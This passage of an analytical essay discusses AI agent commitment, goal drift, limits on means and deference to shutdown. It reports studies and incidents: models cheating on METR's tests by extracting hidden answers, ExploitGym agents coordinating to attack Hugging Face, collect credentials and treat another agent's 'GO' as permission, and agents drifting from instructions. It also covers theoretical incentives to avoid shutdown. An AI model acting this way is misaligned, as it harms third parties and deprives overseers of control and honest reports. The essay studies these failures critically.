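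Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually partial. The agent can choose Tuesday night for the move and leave the order of the files for later. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that such plans settle practical issues, pose problems about means and filter the possible solutions. Once the agent has chosen the time, it has to find a way to make a backup beforehand, and it can ignore any backup that would still be running when the move begins.

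Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for artificial agents. They complained that existing planning programs replanned as if the world would not change in the meantime. In their design, a filter normally discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, but an override lets through anything that looks important enough, such as a sign that the new database is losing records. The agent will be fickle if the override is too sensitive and fixated if it is not sensitive enough.

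Bratman argues that it can be rational for an agent to keep to a plan even when reconsidering would lead to a better result. Not reconsidering is mostly a habit, he says, and we should judge a habit by how well it serves the agent over many occasions. This argument is convincing when the agent would have to do most of the reconsidering to find out whether it would help. It is much less convincing when the agent already has the evidence. For example, an agent that has just read a cancellation notice saves no effort by refusing to think about it.

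### Three rules for dropping an intention

AI researchers made commitment precise by stating when an agent can drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990) did this in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, and Rao and Georgeff (1991) used the same approach in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* to distinguish three commitment strategies. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, which this school of agent design represents separately. An intention is something the agent has committed itself to bringing about.

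| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It never abandons an impossible task |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | It finishes a job that nobody wants any more |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | It abandons a good plan when something unsettles its goals |

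If the supplier deletes the new database, the blind agent keeps trying to move records into it, while the single-minded agent stops. But if the company cancels the contract and the database stays online until the end of the month, the single-minded agent carries on, because the move is still possible. The open-minded agent stops in both cases, provided that the cancellation changes its goals, though it would also stop if a persuasive but mistaken article changed them.

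Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. They prove from this that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, because only that belief lets it drop the intention. If the task is impossible, the belief will be false. The theorem is about logic, not language models, but its result resembles the behavior of the coding agents that claimed success on impossible tasks when they had no acceptable way to fail.

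The single-minded rule can also make an agent give up far too soon. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. An agent that merely suspects a job is impossible therefore no longer believes that success is possible, and has to drop its intention. But an agent that faces repeated failure may be right to try again even when the task is probably unsolvable. The logic needs probabilities to handle such cases.

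A rule for dropping intentions also has to distinguish actual success from expected success. In a puzzle from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, a hero plans to rescue Little Nell from an approaching train. He is so sure his plan will work that he concludes she is in no danger and drops it. Rao and Georgeff avoid this result because their agent also knows that it may fail if it doesn't carry out its intended actions. A database agent would make the hero's mistake if it marked the backup as done because it was scheduled.

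Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent would stop moving records if the company no longer wanted them moved, but it would ignore the article about another method as long as its own could still work. This seems a good default for delegated work, because failing to notice that the goal has changed can make the whole job worthless, while switching between workable methods rarely gains much. The strategy does badly when the chosen method still works but has become very slow.

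### Bold and cautious agents

None of these rules determines how often an agent should check whether its dropping condition applies. Kinny and Georgeff studied this question in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes appeared and later vanished, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. The grid kept changing while the agent planned its route.

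Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the points available from all the holes that appeared.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents kept stopping to confirm plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Longer planning times favoured bold agents. These results fit Pollack and Ringuette's hypothesis that the right strategy depends largely on the environment, and they are evidence against giving an agent the same level of commitment for every job.

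Tileworld makes commitment simpler than it usually is. A bold agent with an outdated plan wastes some steps but does no other damage, and the overall goal of scoring points never changes. The experiments therefore test commitment to plans and don't show when an agent should question its overall goal.

### How often to reconsider

Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan exactly when doing so would change the plan. It usually can't know in advance when that is, but it can reconsider at regular intervals. The following small model only illustrates how to choose the interval.

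Suppose each review costs *r*. At every step there is a small probability *m* that the goal goes stale, meaning that further work on it is useless, and each step wasted on a stale goal costs *L*. If the agent reviews its goal every *T* steps, reviews cost *r*/*T* per step. A goal that goes stale between two reviews does so about halfway through on average, which wastes about *T*/2 steps. The total cost per step is therefore roughly

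*r*/*T* + *mLT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*r*/(*mL*))

With *r* = 4, *L* = 1 and *m* = 0.02, the best interval is √400, or 20 steps.

| Steps between reviews | Cost of reviews per step | Cost of stale work per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
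| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of *m*, so if the goal goes stale four times as often, with *m* at 0.08, the interval halves to 10 steps. An interval half or twice the ideal length raises the total by only a quarter, so a rough estimate of *m* is enough. But reviewing at every step makes the total ten times as large as reviewing every 20 steps.

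The formula overstates the waste in long intervals, because a goal that has already gone stale can't go stale again before the next review. An exact calculation gives best intervals of 23 and 14 steps instead of 20 and 10. Using the formula's shorter intervals adds less than 4% to the cost.

The harm done by stale work, *L*, matters as much as the rate of change, *m*. If the agent is deleting old records that the company turns out to need, *L* might be 25 instead of 1. With *m* at 0.02, the agent should then review its goal every 4 steps.

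In the model, reviews are never wrong. If 5% of them wrongly led the agent to abandon a good goal, with a loss of 100 each time, the expected loss from each review would increase by 5. That would raise *r* from 4 to 9 and the best interval from 20 steps to 30. An agent with poor judgement should therefore reconsider less often, unless somebody else can do the reviewing.

### Replanning by language models

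Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that language-model agents can also replan too often. They tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like network that the agent could only partly see. Some agents never planned, some wrote a new plan at every step, and others did so every two, four or more steps. Intermediate frequencies worked best in both environments. In the network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, which suggests that it kept abandoning its earlier plans.

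Models asked to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had more success training Llama 3.1 8B to choose when to plan. In Crafter, it slightly outscored the much larger 70B model that lacked this training, while generating 85% less text.

After the last stage of this training, which rewarded results in the game, the share of plans the agent completed rose from 16% to 20%, and the share it appropriately dropped rose from 35% to 41%, as judged by another language model. The agent seems to have got better at telling which plans to keep, since it would probably have dropped fewer if training had only made it more stubborn.

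*PilotRL* (2025) found that updating the plan at every step, rather than at some intermediate interval, worked best for an agent tested on BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid world. Updating it every five steps reduced the success rate by about 15%. The agent also took 24.5 steps per task, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two steps and fewer still when it updated at every step. Outdated plans evidently hurt performance in this environment. But the method had trained the agent to update at every step, so the longer intervals may have put it at a disadvantage.

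An agent can avoid many useless reviews of its plan by reconsidering only when something unexpected happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that replans only when its partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, replanning more often than this did not increase the reward. The agent replanned twice per episode and earned 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490. When a separate language model decided when to replan, it did so 119 times and the reward was 1,480.

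*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) uses a related method for agents that act in simulated physical spaces. The agent measures how much its situation has changed since it made its plan, and discards the plan once the change passes a threshold.

Both methods work only if the agent observes the relevant change. Cancelling a contract changes nothing in either database, so an agent that watches only the databases will see no reason to stop. It still needs an occasional scheduled check with whoever wanted the work done.

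### Measuring goal drift

Replanning changes how an agent pursues its goal, whereas drift can replace the goal itself. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage the investments of a fictional firm. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. Over 30 simulated trading quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

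Their main drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent puts into stocks that suit its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions told the agent to pursue its "one and only goal" and ignore the other goal.

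The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the highest scores under the simple profit instruction, both above 0.9. Some of this drift may have been sensible, since a human manager who received repeated letters about pollution might reasonably suspect that a bare instruction to make money had left something out.

Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue profits until they reached a target, then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. The agents drifted more from the main goal when the temporary phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after a temporary phase of 64 quarters, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the old ones. Agents were generally worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

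Much of the behaviour called "drift" is fixation. An agent that keeps its oil shares after the profit phase ends departs from its main goal only because it is stuck on a temporary one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in teams of agents. An agent assigned to check answers may reject results that already satisfy the overall task, because it gives too much weight to its own goal of approving only answers that are beyond doubt.

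Arike and colleagues tested whether drift occurs because the original instructions end up too far back in the text the model is processing. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone does not seem to explain most of it. When they instead replaced only the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

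Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with a strongly worded profit goal on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted in 30 quarters.

The same models did worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, a model that had already drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version with a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The other models usually identified the right goal and invested new money to meet it, but failed to sell the old stocks. A company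 that hands a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one may therefore pass on the cheap model's mistakes.

Unclear instructions caused some of the failures. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when it was told explicitly that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. With vaguer instructions, a low but persistent drift score may show only that the agent interpreted its task differently than the researchers did.

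Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, used more realistic tasks. An agent completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law.

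GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that protected them. In a payments program, the instructions told agents to skip a repeated login check to save time. Under pressure from the comments, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it in that program, though it drifted in the other two experiments. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way in one experiment and exported personal data it had been told to anonymize.

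Violations tended to become more common as the tasks went on, so a short trial at the start would have missed many of them. But each experiment had only ten runs, and the instructions were somewhat artificial because they had to force a choice between two options.

### When a low drift score is bad news

A drift score measures how far an agent has moved from its original goal, so a low score is good only if that goal was worth pursuing and the principal still authorises it. Menon and colleagues also had models rank patients in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages from the administration urged the agent to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept favouring the insured and got low drift scores.

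These models were admirably stable, but in a real hospital their stability would kill people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted more and may have behaved better by the good-ends standard, but a drift score can't show whether they changed course out of concern for the patients or were inconsistent.

Some of the coding agents' violations also look like good engineering. One instruction required agents to write passwords directly into the program. Saebo and colleagues counted it as a violation when an agent didn't, so an agent with no drift would have written less secure code than one that broke this instruction.

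Still, an agent shouldn't change its goal whenever a comment gives a good reason. The company may have had its own reasons for the instruction, and anyone who can edit the code can add a comment. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker could invent a security scare to make an agent ignore legitimate instructions. If the programmer is available, the agent should usually show her the comment and ask. An agent can stay committed to a goal and still take new evidence seriously, as long as it doesn't quietly replace the goal because of evidence it can't check.

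A goal can also lose its authorisation when the principal replaces it. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents pursued profits for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the original instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, perhaps because they missed the edit, which the researchers hadn't announced. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned first.

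Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 both had drift scores close to zero in the original pressure test, but only GPT-5.1 changed its goal when its instructions changed. A test can distinguish a committed agent from a fixated one only if it includes both changes the agent should accept and pressure it should resist.

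## Resourcefulness and limits on means

A coding agent needs last month's sales figures to run a test, but the server that holds them refuses the connection. Trying again takes only persistence, while a resourceful agent looks for another way to get what it needs. It might find a copy of the figures in the project folder, or make up figures after realising that the test would work just as well with them.

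An agent can widen its search in stages. It first varies the step that failed, for instance by using a different program to fetch the file. Next, it considers what the step was for. The test needs numbers in a certain format, and downloading the real ones was only one way to get them. If that doesn't help either, the agent can check whether anything else it has access to would work, including things people put there for another purpose.

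This last stage produces the cleverest fixes and the worst breaches. Suppose the agent finds that another program has stored a temporary copy of the figures. Reading the copy is a neat solution if it is in the project folder, but it takes the agent outside its authorised scope if the copy is in the payroll department's folder, which somebody forgot to lock. The same command works equally well on either folder, so an agent that ranks its options only by how likely they are to work has no reason to prefer one to the other.

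A helpless agent reports that the server is down and stops, even though its working folder contains a copy of the figures it needs. An unscrupulous agent treats every available means as permitted, so it assumes it may use any password that works. But an agent can have access to something without having permission to use it, just as a plumber hired to fix the sink could open every drawer in the house but isn't allowed to.

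Nobody can list in advance every means an agent may use. A programmer may not have said that her agent can invent figures for a test, but she would be annoyed if it asked. An agent limited to the means she mentioned could do very little, but it would be unscrupulous to treat everything she didn't forbid as permitted. A better default depends on who owns the means. The agent can improvise fairly freely with the files she gave it, but it needs permission to use anything that belongs to somebody else. Her approval isn't always enough, since she can't authorise it to use another company's server.

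Difficult tasks make breaches more likely, even if the agent has no preference for breaking rules. Suppose an agent can get the figures it needs in ten ways, eight permitted and two not, and tries them in random order. The chance that its first choice is a breach is 20%. If it has tried six permitted ways and all have failed, two of the remaining four are breaches, so the chance rises to 50%. Once all eight have failed, it is 100%. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually try unauthorised means unless something rules them out.

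### Why almost any end favours resources

Money, computing power and access to other people's systems, for example through a stolen password, help with nearly any task. An agent also can't finish a task if somebody switches it off halfway through. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) turned these observations into a general argument about very capable AI.

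Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) sets out Bostrom's version of the argument. The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, even just calculating the digits of π. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and gains better technology and more resources. Bostrom infers that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue these things, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent that only wanted digits of π could still make use of unlimited hardware, and it might have a reason to eliminate people who threatened to interfere. Bostrom therefore suggests that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

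Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

A defender of Bostrom could say that getting resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

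### Goals drawn at random

Gallow then uses decision theory to find out what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats the strength of its desire for each possible outcome as a random number, independent of the others, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the strengths of its desires for the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, even if one is to acquire resources and the other is to dance.

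With three or more options, the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an action leads to its possible outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This equals σ for an action with one certain outcome, but only σ/2 for an action with four equally likely outcomes, because the highs and lows partly cancel out. The more predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias can be slight, as in Gallow's illustration with three actions, where the agent's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

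The agent also tends to keep its options open. Suppose one prize appears each day for ten days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If its desires for all ten prizes come from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

For a similar reason, the agent often prefers to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it have whichever of two outcomes it likes better, while changing them gives it one fixed outcome. When the agent's desires for these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two thirds of the time.

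None of these is a bias towards survival or resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so an agent that favours keeping its options open may prefer to risk death. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is partly true but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion.

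Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a different objection, that AI systems might want power to some extent but not strongly enough to destroy humanity. A state, for example, can seek power without destroying its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about their people.

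Gallow's reply works well against an argument that assumes total ignorance of an agent's goals. But developers always know something about those goals, because they train the agent to complete tasks rather than drawing its goals at random. If we know that an agent is trying to make a test pass within the hour, we can predict that the password to the test server would help and that using it would take only a few seconds. Gallow's theorems therefore shouldn't reassure a principal who already knows what her agent is trying to do. Gallow himself says that identifying the dangers of AI requires empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have.

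### Temperance as a safeguard

Berberich and Diepold hope to remove the danger by giving machines the right character. For Aristotle, temperance concerns bodily pleasures, and they extend it to the rewards that a learning machine tries to accumulate. They compare the fear of an AI that improves itself without limit to Aristotle's remark that an irrational being's desire for pleasure is insatiable. A temperate machine, they argue, would never want limitless self-improvement, because that would be an excess. A powerful machine could rewrite a restriction added as an extra layer of code, but a temperate one wouldn't want to get rid of its temperance, because temperance would be part of its character.

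The first claim is true almost by definition. Temperance means wanting the right amount, so a temperate machine doesn't want too much. The claim describes success but gives engineers no way to achieve or check for it.

More seriously, an agent can pursue resources without having an appetite for them. A person who isn't greedy might raise millions to build a hospital, and a machine that got no reward for extra computing power could still acquire a lot of it as a means to another end. Berberich and Diepold can reply that practical wisdom decides how much is appropriate, as they think it does for every virtue. But then a temperate machine is safe only if it also has practical wisdom, which is much harder to build.

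Gallow's work gives some support to the claim that a temperate machine would want to stay temperate, since agents with random desires often lean towards keeping them. But a greedy machine would also lean towards staying greedy, so this stability is an advantage only if the engineers get the machine's character right from the start.

Further training can also change a machine's character regardless of its preferences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which a model increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour.

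Berberich and Diepold also suggest that a machine should always be uncertain about its reward function. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward something measurable instead, which stops being a good measure once the machine tries to maximise it. If the charity's fundraising agent thinks that donations may not be all the charity wants, it has a reason to hesitate before sending a false appeal. But its uncertainty has to extend to what the charity wants besides donations. An agent that only wondered whether to maximise this month's donations or this year's might send the appeal anyway.

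A more modest kind of temperance may be more useful in practice. An agent that needs to read one file could request access to only that file, even if the programmer would let it read the whole disk. This restraint doesn't depend on any theory of self-improvement, and the programmer can check it by comparing the access the agent requested with the access it used.

### Settling for good enough

Satisficing is one way to make restraint precise. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing agent stops searching at the first option that meets a threshold. If the charity sets the threshold at £2 per email, the agent can stop when it finds an honest appeal that raises £2, and it may never discover that a lie would raise £3.

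But the lie also meets the threshold, so the agent would send the lie if it tested that first. If the charity raises the threshold to £2.50, the honest appeal no longer meets it, and the agent keeps looking until it finds the lie. A threshold limits how much the agent tries to achieve, but not the means it uses.

An agent with a modest goal can also take excessive measures to be certain of reaching it. An agent that has to raise exactly £10,000 might open several extra accounts in case one fails, or hide its plans from a director who might cancel the campaign. Many coding tasks already have modest goals, because a test either passes or fails and there is nothing to gain beyond a pass. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' experiments still cheated to pass.

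### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits an agent's means as well as its ambition. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Such an agent looks for the most profitable strategy, however strange. A quantilizer instead starts from a range of actions that people already trust, such as those a competent employee might take. It ranks them by how well they are likely to achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction *f*, and picks one of those at random.

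Let *b*(*a*) be the probability of an action *a* in the trusted range, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses *a* with probability *q*(*a*). This is *b*(*a*)/*f* if the action is in the best fraction and zero if it isn't, so it is never more than *b*(*a*)/*f*. Adding up over all actions,

expected harm = Σ *q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*f*) × Σ *b*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

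The last sum is the expected harm of choosing from the trusted range without ranking, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*f* times as high. If *f* is 0.1 and the expected harm without ranking is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01/0.1, or 0.1.

Suppose the charity has 1,000 appeals written by its own staff, all equally likely, and ten of them contain a harmful lie. A false appeal has a harm of 1 and an honest one has a harm of 0. Lies tend to raise more money, so all ten might be among the appeals that raise the most.

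| Fraction kept (*f*) | Appeals kept | False appeals among them, at worst | Chance of sending a false one, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

This bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows which appeals are false. An agent that always picked the most lucrative appeal would send a false one every time if that appeal was false. With *f* at 0.01, however, the quantilizer could also send a false appeal every time.

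The bound depends on the quality of the trusted range. If 5% of the staff's appeals were false instead of 1%, the bound would be 0.5. The bound also applies only to a single choice. If the agent makes a fresh choice for each of 20 campaigns, the chance of at least one false appeal can reach 88%, compared with 18% for choosing from the staff's appeals without ranking them.

The same inequality limits what the quantilizer can achieve. If employees would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *f* at 0.1 will solve it at most once in 1,000. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose job is to find something nobody has thought of. A designer can raise the limit by making *f* smaller, but this weakens the protection against harm by the same factor.

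The trusted range might describe one employee working alone, whose actions do little damage. But hundreds of agents that combine their discoveries may do harm that no individual employee could, and a bound calculated for one agent at a time doesn't cover that harm.

A quantilizer also does not distinguish authorised means from unauthorised ones. If employees often look in the unlocked payroll folder, looking there falls within the trusted range. Designers would do better to remove the means they know are unauthorised and apply the quantilizer to the rest, where it can guard against harms they did not foresee.

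### Cheating in METR's tests

How capable an agent appears can depend heavily on whether its testers count successes achieved by forbidden means. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

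METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
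| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, which counts cheating as success, probably overstates the model's ability, because finding the hidden answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could do the work. The lowest, which counts cheating as failure, may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

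The rate of cheating doesn't apply to ordinary programming either. Many everyday programming tasks have no hidden answer to find, and METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

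In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models to see what they could do, but it had meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another.

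METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This is much what one would expect of agents that keep searching after they run out of permitted means.

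The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had got them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include that check. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on their attempts to look up solutions.

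Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. An agent can do serious damage to a stranger without any hostility if it treats the stranger's property as a means to its goal.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. In one case, an agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. But the second agent had no more right than the first to approve an attack on Hugging Face. An agent that can't tell a principal's permission from another agent's encouragement will come to treat almost any action as authorised if it asks enough other agents.

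The incident also involved something like instrumental convergence on a small scale. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it doesn't show that agents with almost any goal would do the same, because these agents were working on similar hacking tasks, for which credentials are obviously useful, and they influenced one another.

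Other agents found the message board and refused to take part. Some called the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so agents that can join an attack don't necessarily do so. The share of attackers among participants, 700 out of 1,200, isn't a misconduct rate for agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most don't appear among the participants.

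The agents attacked a real company, but under conditions far from ordinary use. They lacked the instructions and safety checks that customers' agents have, and they spent an extraordinary amount of reasoning on hacking tasks. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This figure is OpenAI's own, and it may not apply to customers who write their own instructions.

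METR's investigation had limits too. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. The agents under investigation had also disguised commands in about 7% of the records that METR examined, though only on a small scale.

### Willingness and skill

Testers can look for this kind of behaviour in a simulation, without harming a real organisation, but they need to interpret the results carefully. Suppose they give two models a task on a simulated network and count how often each one attacks computers outside the task's scope without being asked. The newer model completes such an attack in 28% of runs and the older one in 7%.

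Suppose too that the testers have switched off the filters that normally block dangerous actions. This is sensible, since a filter that blocked every attack would hide what the models themselves tend to do. But 28% is then not the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody, because that agent would normally have filters, and most office tasks would give it much less opportunity to attack.

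The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret, because a completed attack requires both willingness and skill. If both models attempted attacks in 35% of runs, the newer one succeeded in 80% of its attempts and the older one in 20%, which would make the newer model more skilled but no more willing to attack. If they were equally skilled, the newer model attempted attacks four times as often. To tell how much of the difference was due to willingness, engineers would need to know how often each model tried and failed.

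## Deference and independence

A coding agent that goes outside its authorised scope will do much less damage if it stops when the programmer tells it to. Deference therefore guards against faults in the agent's other dispositions, and it can do so before anyone knows which disposition is at fault.

Suppose the programmer sees her agent deleting records that the company needs and tells it to stop. A wilful agent finishes the batch because it is sure the records are duplicates. A servile agent stops at once, but it would just as readily delete the company's accounts the day before an audit if a manager asked it to.

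An agent can avoid both vices because it can accept correction without obeying every order. Accepting correction means letting people stop, inspect or change the agent. For example, an agent can refuse to delete the accounts and still let the manager switch it off.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent's goal is to satisfy a particular human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

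Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits, a human who makes no mistakes allows the action when it is good and switches the agent off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent gains 4 by deferring, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

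An agent gains from letting a human switch it off because the human's decision carries information about whether the agent's action is good. A power cut would also stop the agent, but it would stop good actions as often as bad ones, so the agent would gain nothing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

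Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

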